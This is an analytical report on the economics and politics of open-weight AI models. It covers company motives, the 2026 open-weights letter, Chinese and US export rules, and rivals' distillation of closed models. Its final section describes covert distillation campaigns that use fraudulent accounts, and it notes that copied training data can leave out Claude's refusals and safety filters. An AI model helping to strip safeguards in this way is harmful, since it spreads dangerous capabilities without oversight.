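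Zuckerberg also changed his argument about safety. In 2025 he gave safety as a reason to keep models closed, but in the August essay he argues that wide distribution makes AI safe. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he writes, that person would win in court even when wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today. He thinks the same holds for cybersecurity, because defenders will have more computing power than attackers and sometimes better models. He is less certain about biological and chemical weapons, where he sees few precedents to learn from, and says that Meta should adjust its strategy if harmful cases emerge. If Meta had already released the weights openly, it could not recall the copies in circulation.

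The essay promises only that "we will resume releasing some open source models soon", which does not commit Meta to publishing its best ones. A hosted service could also bring AI to billions of people. Zuckerberg attributes the timing to the new laboratories being "up and running", which may well be part of the reason. But a commercial calculation explains Meta's record better than a settled belief in openness. Meta opened its models when it sold no access to them, became cautious when it was spending heavily to catch up, and now publishes models that are no longer its best.

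### What OpenAI opened

Days after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been on the wrong side of history about open source. OpenAI released gpt-oss that August.

According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI approved the release partly because gpt-oss was behind the best closed models, including its own GPT-5, which it launched two days later. This is a reasonable safety argument, because a weaker model adds less to what criminals can already do. A company protecting its sales would make the same choice, because few people who need GPT-5 will settle for gpt-oss. It is unclear from the release which reason mattered more. Altman's regret did lead OpenAI to change its policy, but not for the models that earn it most of its money.

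According to AI Frontiers, Meta and OpenAI are converging from opposite directions on the same policy of releasing open models behind the frontier and keeping frontier models closed. This matches the statistical evidence that companies open a model less often the further it leads its rivals.

### Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba

*Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) quotes a March 2024 interview with Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, which had not yet published any of its Kimi models. Yang said that if he had a leading model, "open-sourcing it would very likely be irrational". He said laggards might do it, or release a small model, to stir things up, because such a model had no value otherwise. He expected closed developers to end up with better models because they could concentrate talent and capital.

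Moonshot then did what Yang had expected laggards to do and published the weights of its model Kimi K2. In August 2025, an interviewer asked him whether this was a matter of belief or a market manoeuvre, and he said it was a mix of both. He thought that publishing the weights did not improve the base model but helped to find customers. For example, a start-up could train a specialised legal agent on top of K2 and give it its own tools.

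Yang's earlier remark is better evidence because he made it before he had a policy of open release to defend. It also includes one of the few hints from a founder that a follower might publish a model to disrupt the market. His later remark conflicts with some of the data. Jamison and Yu found that, for five other owners of open models, wider use of one model was correlated with a better successor, although they could not rule out other causes.

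Moonshot has since moved closer to the position in which Yang thought openness would be irrational. When Kimi K3 launched in July 2026, it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of website coding, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Moonshot published the weights eleven days later. But K3 led in one kind of task, and by most measures open models were still months behind. With K3.1 Pro, Moonshot was the only seller for the first twelve days, and its licence makes large hosts negotiate. If the company one day has the best model overall and still releases the weights, either Yang was wrong in 2024 or he now values openness for its own sake.

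Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, gave a more idealistic account in a 2024 interview. He said that the advantages of closed models are temporary and that even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and said that contributing to it earned DeepSeek respect. He wanted to reach the technical frontier rather than make a quick profit.

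R1 made DeepSeek famous around the world in January 2025. It could have kept its next models closed and charged for them, but it went on publishing weights, including those of V4 Flash. This supports Liang's account of his motives, and his record is more consistent than Zuckerberg's. But DeepSeek became famous without overtaking the leaders, so it too has not had to decide whether to publish while in the lead. If Liang is right that secrecy gains little time, DeepSeek also gave up less by publishing than a leader would. Respect also has commercial uses, such as helping with recruitment.

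Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, has explained the company's policy in purely commercial terms. He said open models benefit Alibaba because they "drive demand for AI", and customers then need computing to train and run models. This is Spolsky's argument about complements, since Alibaba has a large business selling that computing. In 2026, Tsai contrasted companies like Alibaba and Google, which sell everything from cloud computing to applications, with developers that have only models to sell and struggle to make money from open ones.

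Alibaba's cloud revenue grew by 34% in the year to the September quarter of 2025. Kotasthane and colleagues attribute much of the growth in its AI business to developers who use free Qwen models on its paid servers, although total revenue doesn't measure those developers' contribution. Tsai's reasoning also doesn't explain why Alibaba kept the weights of its top "Max" models private until August 2026 and then offered Qwen4-Max by subscription only. If Alibaba cared only about demand for computing, it should have published its best models first. Like Meta, Alibaba seems to charge for access when it has a model that people will pay extra for.

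Kotasthane and colleagues reject another common explanation, that Chinese developers publish weights because American chip controls leave them too few servers for their customers. They point out that Alibaba has more computing power than any other Chinese company and publishes the most, while start-ups with less have often tried to keep their models closed. This is a good objection to the general claim, but a server shortage may still explain Moonshot's decision, since the company had to turn subscribers away from Kimi K3 and has no cloud business to promote.

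Kotasthane and colleagues also list an attack on American developers' revenue among the motives for China's open releases, but the statements they quote support this only weakly. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI, said that Chinese developers share their models because they can't win with closed ones, and compared the result to a study group. He was describing how followers keep up. Open releases may well reduce the income of OpenAI and Anthropic, but the claim that Chinese developers release models for that purpose is mostly an inference by outsiders.

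### Who signed the open-weights letter

The success of Kimi K3 led officials in Washington to consider restricting Chinese models, and in July 2026 American companies had to take sides within a few days. On 24 July, twenty-five companies and organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging policymakers not to restrict open-weight models too early. Willison (2026) says in *Open letters about AI development* that Microsoft organised the letter. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared it in his first post on X.

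The letter argues that open models cut costs, increase competition and free customers from dependence on a single supplier. It acknowledges that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argues that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that a few closed models would be "single points of failure". It asks the government to give start-ups access to computing and to invest in shared training data and tools. It also defends distillation as an ordinary technique and calls for targeted legal remedies when someone unlawfully takes from a closed model.

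| Company | When it signed | What it mainly sells |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 24 July | Chips |
| Microsoft | 24 July | Software and cloud computing |
| Meta | 24 July | Advertising |
| Mistral | 24 July | Open-weight models and related services |
| Google | 25–26 July | Advertising, cloud computing and closed models |
| OpenAI | 25–26 July | Closed models |
| Amazon | By 28 July | Retail and cloud computing |
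| Anthropic | Did not sign | Closed models |

The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* points out that many of the first signers stood to gain from the spread of open models. Start-up investors such as Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator also signed, and a start-up that can use a free model needs less of their money to get going.

Signing the letter, though, went partly against Meta's and Mistral's commercial interests. Kimi K3 competes most directly with other open models, so a ban on Chinese ones alone would have removed the two companies' strongest competitor from the American market. The letter never mentions China, and they may have feared that a ban would soon extend to all open weights. But in August, Zuckerberg went further and wrote that restricting foreign open models was not an effective solution. He asked instead for looser American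 rules on training data and for the freedom to distil, which would help Meta catch up.

OpenAI's conduct that week is harder to read as a matter of principle:

- On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. An OpenAI spokesperson supported open source "within a national framework", which the company had not spelled out.
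- On 23 July, its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that "having more models is a good thing". According to Fortune (2026), he stopped short of saying directly that he opposed a ban.
- On 24 July, OpenAI was missing from the letter, and Altman said he was "glad to see" the support for open weights.
- Over the weekend, OpenAI signed.

By the end of those four days, most of the industry had signed and staying out had become conspicuous, but OpenAI's business had not changed. Signing did not oblige OpenAI to publish anything. Newcomer quotes Dean Ball, who works on policy at OpenAI, as expecting the government to create "large amounts of regulatory risk" for anyone who used Chinese models, rather than ban them. Newcomer also wonders whether Ball wanted the government to do this.

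Google signed the open-weights letter the same weekend. Amazon's signature was more notable, because Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor, as State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026) points out. Four months after signing, Amazon gave away Ergo. By early August, the letter had 235 signatories, including many companies that earn money by hosting open models.

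### Anthropic and the charge of self-protection

Anthropic was the only leading developer that refused to sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to critics in a company post on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He was most worried that an authoritarian government would build the strongest AI and use it for conquest or repression, whether or not it published the weights.

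His second worry was misuse in cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open weights may be riskier here, but he argued that banning American businesses from using them would not help, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He instead proposed tighter controls on chip exports to China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

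David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, was the White House's AI czar in October 2025 when he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that a company bends public rules to its own advantage. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks repeated the accusation in August 2026, claiming that Anthropic frightens the government into strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet, which eliminates start-ups and open models.

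Sacks has a point about the effects. A closed developer controls who uses its model, so it can comply with rules on licensing, exports and liability for misuse more easily than an open developer can. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising open weights would favour closed systems, and that a few dominant companies might then shape further rules to keep newcomers out.

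All three of Amodei's measures would probably help Anthropic commercially. He says distillation brings Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. Without it, Anthropic could sell each new model for longer before a free equivalent appeared. Chip controls would slow the same competitors. Compulsory tests would apply to Anthropic too, but if its model failed, it could add filters and monitoring and keep selling. An open developer whose model failed might have to keep the weights private.

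It does not follow that Anthropic wants the measures for that reason. Amodei rejected a ban, the policy that would have protected Anthropic's sales most directly. He acknowledged that a ban would shield American companies from competition, but added that "that has never been my goal". This went against Anthropic's commercial interest, although it was easier to say on 27 July than a week earlier, because much of the industry had by then come out against a ban. He also welcomed proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. The burden would then fall on companies near the frontier, including Moonshot and perhaps Meta, rather than on start-ups in general.

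Anthropic has also backed rules that would burden it. In Massachusetts, it supported a version of a safety bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that did not comply. OpenAI endorsed a weaker version without those provisions. But when the White House reported a security vulnerability in Anthropic's models that summer, the company disputed its severity, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). The government then imposed the export controls that took Fable and Mythos offline for nearly three weeks. A company can favour testing and still think that a particular finding is wrong, though a critic could say that Anthropic likes strict rules until they apply to its own products.

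Amodei says he has held these views for years, and he set them out in an essay six months before the letter, so they cannot be a reaction to Kimi K3. But Anthropic has always sold closed models, so its safety argument and its commercial interest have supported the same position. It has made no reversal like Meta's that would help to tell the two motives apart.

Proof of a selfish motive would not make the argument false either. Amodei disputes the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using easily available materials, while a defence would take years at best. Anthropic has a commercial reason to believe this, and Nvidia and Meta have an equally strong one to doubt it. Amodei wants to settle the question by testing models before release. A test that found a real danger would justify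 restrictions even if Anthropic profited from them.

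## Government policy on open models in China and the United States

A government may encourage open release to get its factories using AI, to win respect abroad for its technology, or to give its army models that no foreign supplier can switch off, all without wanting to hurt a foreign company. Official documents that name weakening a rival as an aim would be good evidence that a state spreads models for that purpose, as would spending or rules that make little sense otherwise. China and the United States both officially support open-weight models, but officials in both countries have also looked for ways to restrict them.

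### Five explanations of China's openness

Kotasthane and colleagues, writing for the Takshashila Institution in India, give five explanations for the Chinese releases: low training costs, prestige, damage to American developers' revenue, cheap capital, and sales of cloud computing and hardware. They expect China's openness to last because several reasons support it. Not all of these reasons are the state's, and only one depends on American companies losing money.

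DeepSeek reported that training R1 cost $294,000 on 512 Nvidia chips. But Kotasthane and colleagues cite an estimate of about $200 million for training a frontier open-weight model in 2026, nearly 700 times as much, so R1's cost explains little about Kimi K3. Chinese developers save money by building on each other's published models, and Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI claims that they spend less than a tenth of what the top American companies spend on training. Low costs explain how a company can afford to give its model away, but not why it doesn't sell the model for a larger profit.

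The Chinese government cares more about prestige than about taking customers from American companies. Kotasthane and colleagues see no evidence that the state took part in DeepSeek's breakthrough, but they think the praise it won abroad led officials to promote open models and delay restricting them. In July 2026, Xi spoke in person at the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time. He announced a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) with 29 founding members and promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes. Moonshot had unveiled Kimi K3 the day before, and a free model that rivals the best American ones is good publicity for such an offer.

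Beijing could see an advantage in leaving OpenAI and Anthropic less money for their next models. Kotasthane and colleagues support the idea that it intends this harm, but they quote entrepreneurs and an outside analyst rather than officials. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, mentions the motive only as a possibility, noting that open models challenge the American companies' high prices and so could appeal to China's leaders if they want to retaliate against American chip controls. A government with this aim might keep quiet about it, so the lack of official statements does not rule it out.

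One explanation for China's open models is cheap capital. Capital controls keep household savings in a state-dominated banking system, which can therefore fund favoured industries cheaply. State-led investment in semiconductors has exceeded $150 billion since 2014, and provinces offer vouchers that cover 20 to 50% of the cloud computing costs of training a model. In solar panels and electric cars, easy money led to overcapacity and very low prices. Kotasthane and colleagues see the same pattern in AI, where companies had registered 820 language models with the regulator by early 2026, and they regard open release as a way to survive once prices fall to zero. This argument explains low prices better than it explains free weights, because a company in a price war can cut its API price without releasing its model's weights.

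Much of the state's money also seems to support the use of AI in China. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered cloud providers up to half off their electricity bills, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Beijing also subsidises access to models because Chinese consumers are reluctant to pay for software. A government whose main aim was to take customers from OpenAI would have more reason to subsidise foreign customers than Chinese ones, although lower costs at home also help companies sell cheaply abroad.

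The last explanation is that free models increase demand for things China sells, such as cloud computing, power equipment and chips. Data centres need electricity, and China controls more than 80% of every stage of solar panel manufacturing. But a foreign company that downloads Qwen may well run it on American servers powered by gas. Z.ai offers its models through Amazon Web Services, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The explanation also fits Alibaba, which has a large cloud business, better than Moonshot or DeepSeek.

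### The two loops

Luong's own explanation gives the state a larger role and describes two feedback loops. In the digital loop, a Chinese developer publishes a model, others adapt it, and the next developer builds on their improvements. In the physical loop, factories, warehouses and robots use these cheap models and produce data, which developers use to improve the models. Small models that specialise in one task connect the two loops. Such models don't need the most advanced chips, and Nvidia researchers estimate that they cost a tenth to a thirtieth as much as the largest ones. American export controls restrict the chips for training large models, so they do little to stop China from collecting data in its factories.

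If this is right, China gains from openness even if American developers lose nothing. Luong has fairly good evidence for the digital loop. By a count from Epoch AI's data, Chinese open models rose from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025, while American ones rose from 213 to 622. In late 2025, the most downloaded model on Hugging Face was a small one for describing videos, which TikTok's owner ByteDance had built on one of Alibaba's Qwen models. ByteDance benefits from its competitor's openness but keeps its own Doubao models closed.

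The evidence for the physical loop is thinner. At a factory in Guangdong, camera data helped AI to improve quality inspection, which cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved more than $140,000 a year. This example shows that AI can pay for itself in a factory, but not that the data improved anyone else's model. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, complained in 2025 that China's best data was "fragmented and scattered". A developer that publishes weights also receives no automatic record of how people use them, so it may learn less than it would from a hosted service. And the loop would work even if only Chinese factories had the models, so it does more to explain why Beijing wants cheap models than why it lets companies publish them to the world.

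Kotasthane and colleagues cite Luong's paper as showing that China's openness is a deliberate doctrine, not a makeshift response to chip controls. But Luong calls it an open question whether China prefers openness or adopted it out of necessity.

### Whether a shortage of computing explains it

In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, Cheung and Wang (2026) argue that openness suits China because it has too little computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States, which put it two years behind. In 2025, four large American companies invested at least $350 billion in AI, while China's main cloud providers invested less than $40 billion. Luong notes a much higher estimate of $98 billion for China, which is still less than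 a third of the American figure.

A shortage could encourage open release in several ways:

- A developer with too few servers can let other companies host its model.
- A developer that cannot afford many experiments can let outsiders improve its model.
- Chinese chip makers can adapt their products to a published model, which makes developers less dependent on Nvidia. Liang said that it takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's.

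Kotasthane and colleagues object to the claim about hosting. They argue that training a model takes a fixed stock of chips for weeks or months, which a company can build up gradually, while serving it takes more chips with every additional user. A company with a popular model can need ten to a hundred times as many chips to serve it as to train it. Restrictions on chip exports should therefore hurt Chinese companies most when they try to serve the public.

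But Kotasthane and colleagues deny that China lacks the computing to do this, and point to spare capacity at its cloud companies. Luong reports that data centres in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were using only 20 to 30% of their capacity. However, Kotasthane and colleagues also mention pressure on Chinese cloud providers to raise their prices, which suggests that computing is not plentiful everywhere. China could have a surplus of some kinds of computing and a shortage of others. For example, an underused data centre in Inner Mongolia may not have the chips that Moonshot needs for a model with trillions of weights.

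Their other objection is that Alibaba has the most computing power in China and also publishes the most models. This objection is strong if every model counts equally, but much weaker if only each company's best model counts. Alibaba has usually kept its top model closed, while DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, which have far less computing power, publish theirs. Webster thinks Alibaba kept the top Qwen 3.6 model closed for business reasons, since it has the servers to meet demand and wants users to become cloud customers, which is close to what the shortage explanation predicts.

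Other evidence suggests that developers had reasons to publish their models besides limited hosting capacity. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but reconsidered after DeepSeek released R1. Li Zixuan, its director of product, said the company realised that publishing a model could make it famous and still bring in some revenue. He also told an interviewer that American customers would not accept an API from a Chinese company. A company in that position gives up little foreign revenue by publishing its weights, even if it has plenty of servers. Meta also published its Llama models while it had one of the world's largest collections of chips.

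A shortage of servers probably contributed to some start-ups' decisions, but it does not explain why Chinese developers in general release open models. Support for domestic chips is a better reason for the government to back open release. But a developer could give Huawei its weights privately, so publication helps mainly by letting smaller chip makers and outside programmers work with the models too.

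### Orders from Beijing or choices by companies

The Chinese government supported open software long before it had language models to promote. In the early 2000s it paid for Red Flag Linux, a free operating system meant to replace Microsoft Windows, to avoid depending on foreign suppliers. Webster points out that the government's 2017 AI plan already used the phrase "open source and openness", when nobody in government could have foreseen today's models. This history suggests that the government's support for openness has a defensive motive.

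In China, companies rather than the government seem to have made the important decisions about language models. Zhipu opened its models because it had seen DeepSeek become famous. In January 2026, Chinese media reported a dispute inside Alibaba between the technical team, which wanted to publish all the weights, and managers, who cared more about API revenue. The dispute suggests that Beijing had not ordered Alibaba to publish, since an order would have left little to argue about.

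The Chinese government endorsed open models after companies had already begun releasing them. In the summer of 2025, Premier Li Qiang told the World Economic Forum that China was willing to share its technology, and in August the government's "AI+" plan made open-source development a priority. City and provincial governments also invested millions. This sequence fits Stanford HAI's judgment that state support was substantial but not the only cause. Official approval can still influence companies' later decisions, because those that need permits and subsidies have reason to do what the leadership praises.

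Some of the Chinese government's reasons for supporting open models are unrelated to American revenue. According to Cheung and Wang, officials want ministries, banks and the army to have the weights so that they can run models offline on secret data without fear that a supplier will cut them off. However, the government could get private copies for these users without the developer publishing the weights. A stated wish for influence abroad is a clearer reason to publish them. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, argues that countries that adopt free Chinese models will naturally accept the technical standards and rules that come with them. That would be a way to compete with the United States, but Zhang does not speak for the government.

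### How China began to restrict its models

Xi urged a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Webster points out that openness was only the first of four views in the speech, though some observers concluded that Xi had decided in favour of open weights. The second view was that countries should be more aware of the risks and keep AI secure and controllable, and Xi ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. A Chinese regulation on generative AI likewise gives development and security equal weight.

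Webster also considers why Beijing had so far allowed the releases. He doubts that officials fear dissidents with open-weight models, because surveillance of the Chinese internet makes it hard for anyone to reach many people, with or without AI. He thinks cyberattacks and biological weapons are more likely reasons for a future ban. Being behind also gives Beijing some protection, because if a new generation of models is dangerous, American developers will probably find out first, and China can then stop its own companies from publishing. A Zhipu engineer told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changes little, since few people have the hardware to run them at scale, and the United States, which has the hardware, already has better models. This reasoning weakens as the gap between Chinese and American models closes.

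Chinese legal scholars have proposed sorting models into tiers. In May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University presented such a scheme at a meeting held by China's Supreme People's Court. For basic models, developers would only have to file with a regulator. Frontier models would be subject to export controls and a security review, and developers could publish core technology that affects national security only in exceptional cases, if at all. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to ban the publication of any model that could help people make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. By late July, a commentary account run by state television was explaining tiered control to the public.

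Meanwhile, China's Ministry of Commerce was consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, according to press reports cited by Cheung and Wang and by Kotasthane and colleagues. The meetings covered limits on the companies' most advanced models, transfers of training data abroad, and whether to keep letting foreigners download Chinese weights.

On 16 October, the ministry (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology published draft rules. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. The public had until 15 November to comment. A model's core technology, including its weights, would need an export licence if the model passed any of three thresholds:

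- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten in certain respects.

According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached the training threshold, and the largest had used about a fifth of the computing needed to reach it. Four models had passed 2 trillion parameters, including Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. The ranking test could cover many more models, because it counts usage, safety and training efficiency as well as performance, and the draft does not name an official ranking.

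The draft treats open release leniently, as the table shows. The table is based on a law firm's summary, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), and on the ministry's explanation as reported by Xinhua.

| What a Chinese company wants to do | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Export certain AI tools that write and disguise malicious code | Banned |
| Install a model above a threshold on foreign infrastructure | Licence |
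| Install it on the company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Publish it as open source | Automatic licence possible |
| Let foreigners use it through an API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| Export technology that is already public | Outside the controls |

The ministry says an automatic licence would let a company proceed almost as soon as it reports the export. The government would still know about a release in advance and have a procedure in place that it could later make stricter. ChinaTalk notes that the exemption for public technology gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. The exemption also reflects the ministry's inability to control copies already abroad.

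While the catalogue is under review, companies must register before they export any of the listed technologies. Earlier revisions had no such interim requirement. On 22 October, an account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, had completed registration for publishing models openly and licensing them overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, quotes the account as saying that AI companies could continue their commercial plans "as usual". Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, so registration had not stopped even very large releases. Akin wrote on 20 November that it was still unsettled which technologies the final rules would cover and which activities companies had to register.

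The draft may have affected what companies publish. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot reduced their new models' ability to carry out attacks, and that Alibaba withheld its latest flagship's weights. However, Alibaba had also withheld the weights of earlier flagships before the draft existed, and Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 before publishing it in August, two months before the proposal. These companies may have been responding to the same worries as the ministry, or to what it had told them privately.

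Kotasthane and colleagues had predicted in August that China would start restricting its models around late 2028. They thought three things had to happen first. A few large companies had to take over the market, because Beijing cannot coordinate hundreds of developers. Foreign businesses had to depend so heavily on Chinese cloud services that they could not easily leave. And developers elsewhere had to publish enough good models to keep American prices low without China's help. They thought only the first was well under way, but the ministries published their draft ten weeks after the prediction.

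The draft is lenient towards open release, so the forecast was partly right, but it left out a reason that doesn't depend on commercial conditions. According to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, the ministry fears that criminals or other hostile groups could use some of these technologies to attack infrastructure, defence companies and government systems.

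ChinaTalk also suggests that Beijing may now see its best models as a way to put pressure on other countries. In recent years, China has used this catalogue mainly for that purpose, covering technologies on which other countries depend, such as rare-earth processing. The registration rules also cover the sale of Chinese technology companies to foreigners. Meta agreed to buy Manus, a start-up that had moved from China to Singapore, but a Chinese security review forced it to reverse the deal.

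The draft does not restrict cheap APIs and makes open release easy, which would suit a government that wanted to undercut American companies, but also one that wanted prestige or cloud sales. Beijing reserved its outright bans for technologies that could endanger China, such as tools for attacking government networks and models trained on its most sensitive data. So even if Beijing wants to weaken American developers, it is not willing to spread every capability to do so.

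### American support and restrictions

The American government has never had a working rule against publishing weights. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models but did not restrict published weights. Cheung and Wang say the government rescinded it in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect. The Commerce Department formally repealed it only in a rule of 16 November 2026, which describes the older rule as never enforced, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Cheung and Wang conclude that the government has no legal means of controlling weights once a developer has published them.

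The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 went further and promoted open models. According to Luong, it presents them as critical to America's lead in innovation and proposes marketplaces where developers without their own chips could rent computing power. The US government thus links open models to national leadership at least as directly as China's does. It wants to stay ahead, but that falls short of planning to ruin Chinese developers. The Action Plan also had little power over the companies that would have to release the models. When Luong wrote in March 2026, Meta was moving towards closed models, and Luong found no American programme that matched the scale or coordination of China's support.

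Kimi K3 strained this policy. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of secretly distilling an American model, but in the same post he strongly supported open-weight models. On 24 July, Uren (2026) predicted in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration would add Chinese technology companies to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies. This would be a weak defence against open weights. Z.ai kept publishing models after the United States listed it in January 2025. Listing a developer may slow its training of the next model, but it does not remove models that people have already downloaded.

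Other officials and commentators discussed banning models by country of origin or requiring labels that state it. A ban would hurt American customers such as Airbnb, which uses Qwen in its customer service, and criminals could still download the weights from a foreign site. Two senior officials floated a ban in July that would have protected American developers from cheap competition, but Washington did not pursue it.

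The alternative is to compete. An August 2026 article in Just Security argues that export controls can gain time but can no longer determine who leads, because developers around the world publish and adapt models. It says the United States should remain the place where most innovation happens and where countries look for standards. Luong suggests that Congress could have American agencies work on shared technical standards and tests. Congress could also consider asking for reciprocity, since Chinese models on Hugging Face benefit from worldwide feedback while Chinese law restricts the data that foreigners can get in return. If competing means publishing the weights of stronger American models, it also gives criminals more capable models to choose from.

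The US government's most concrete step in late 2026 restricted access to chips rather than the release of model weights. The Commerce Department's November rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre worldwide that gives companies headquartered in China and certain other countries access to more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips provide. The rule closes a gap that let Chinese developers rent chips abroad that they could not buy. Existing data centres have 90 days from the rule's effective date to obtain a licence.

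The rule could lead Chinese developers to release more open models or fewer. If they publish weights because they lack servers, the rule will give them more reason to do so. Kotasthane and colleagues expect tighter chip controls to drive weak developers out of business, which would leave Beijing fewer companies to coordinate and make releases easier to restrict. Both could happen, with more open releases in the next year or two and fewer later.

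### Countries that want to depend on neither

Governments outside China and the United States also have reasons to welcome open weights. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes a cheap model near the frontier as an attractive offer to users worldwide, and Singapore's national AI programme has already built a model on Qwen. A country that has downloaded the weights can keep using them whatever Washington or Beijing decides, whereas foreign users of Claude Fable 5 lost access overnight in June 2026. However, the country still depends on someone else for the next version. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, warns that China's draft controls make future releases uncertain for Indian businesses. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares the free models with Huawei's telecoms business abroad and expects China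 to make countries dependent by selling them the products and services around the models. Xinhua reports that Beijing has also promised WAICO members easier access to technology exports, which gives countries a reason to join and perhaps a reason not to offend China afterwards. Kotasthane and colleagues advise India to use both American and Chinese models while it develops its own applications and data.

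## Reported copying of leading models by rivals

American officials accuse Chinese developers of training some of the models they give away on the outputs of closed American models. If the officials are right, some of the money OpenAI and Anthropic spent on their own models has helped their competitors. Most of the accusers would benefit from being believed, and most of the developers they accuse have said little, so the details of each case matter.

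### What a model can learn from another's answers

Distillation works because a good answer is easier to imitate than to find. A strong model may solve a hard programming problem only after several failed attempts, but a weaker model trained on the finished solution skips that search. Training makes the weaker model more likely to write the same words in reply to the same question. After thousands of examples, it picks up habits that also work on new questions, such as testing a program before moving on. It learns more from written-out reasoning than from an answer alone because it can imitate each step.

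Even a small set of a leading model's answers can be useful for training a rival. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models on the resulting 10,750 examples. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this approach appeals to developers short of computing power because they can reuse the result of one expensive query.

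The stronger model can also grade the weaker one's answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria. Such grades can guide reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and is trained to favor the ones that score well. Because the weaker model finds its own answers, it may become better than the stronger one at some tasks.

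Copying a leading model through distillation captures only part of its abilities. A rival usually has only the text the model produces, while a developer distilling its own model can also use the probabilities that model gave to other possible words. The copy learns few facts that the original was never asked about, and a small model cannot hold all the information in a large one. Reuters likewise concluded that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that developers who rely on it too heavily will depend on other people's breakthroughs.

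Copied reasoning seems to help a model in more subjects than copied facts do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports, from the company's own research, that distillation can help a model reach dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about either. The filters and monitoring around Claude do not transfer to the new model, and whoever assembles the training data can leave out Claude's refusals.

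### Permitted use and covert use

Developers may distil their own models, and other people's open-weight models if the licence allows it. Fedasiuk (2026) notes in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that leading American laboratories distil Chinese open-weight models too. Whether a developer may copy a closed model usually depends on the provider's contract terms. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions. Anthropic's terms forbid it without permission, and the company doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

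Anthropic uses the term "illicit distillation" only for covert, industrial-scale campaigns, which it says usually depend on fraudulent accounts. Fedasiuk makes the same distinction and wants the US government to punish the fraud rather than distillation itself. He argues that a ban on distillation could not be enforced, because any legitimate customer can use the answers it has paid for as training data.

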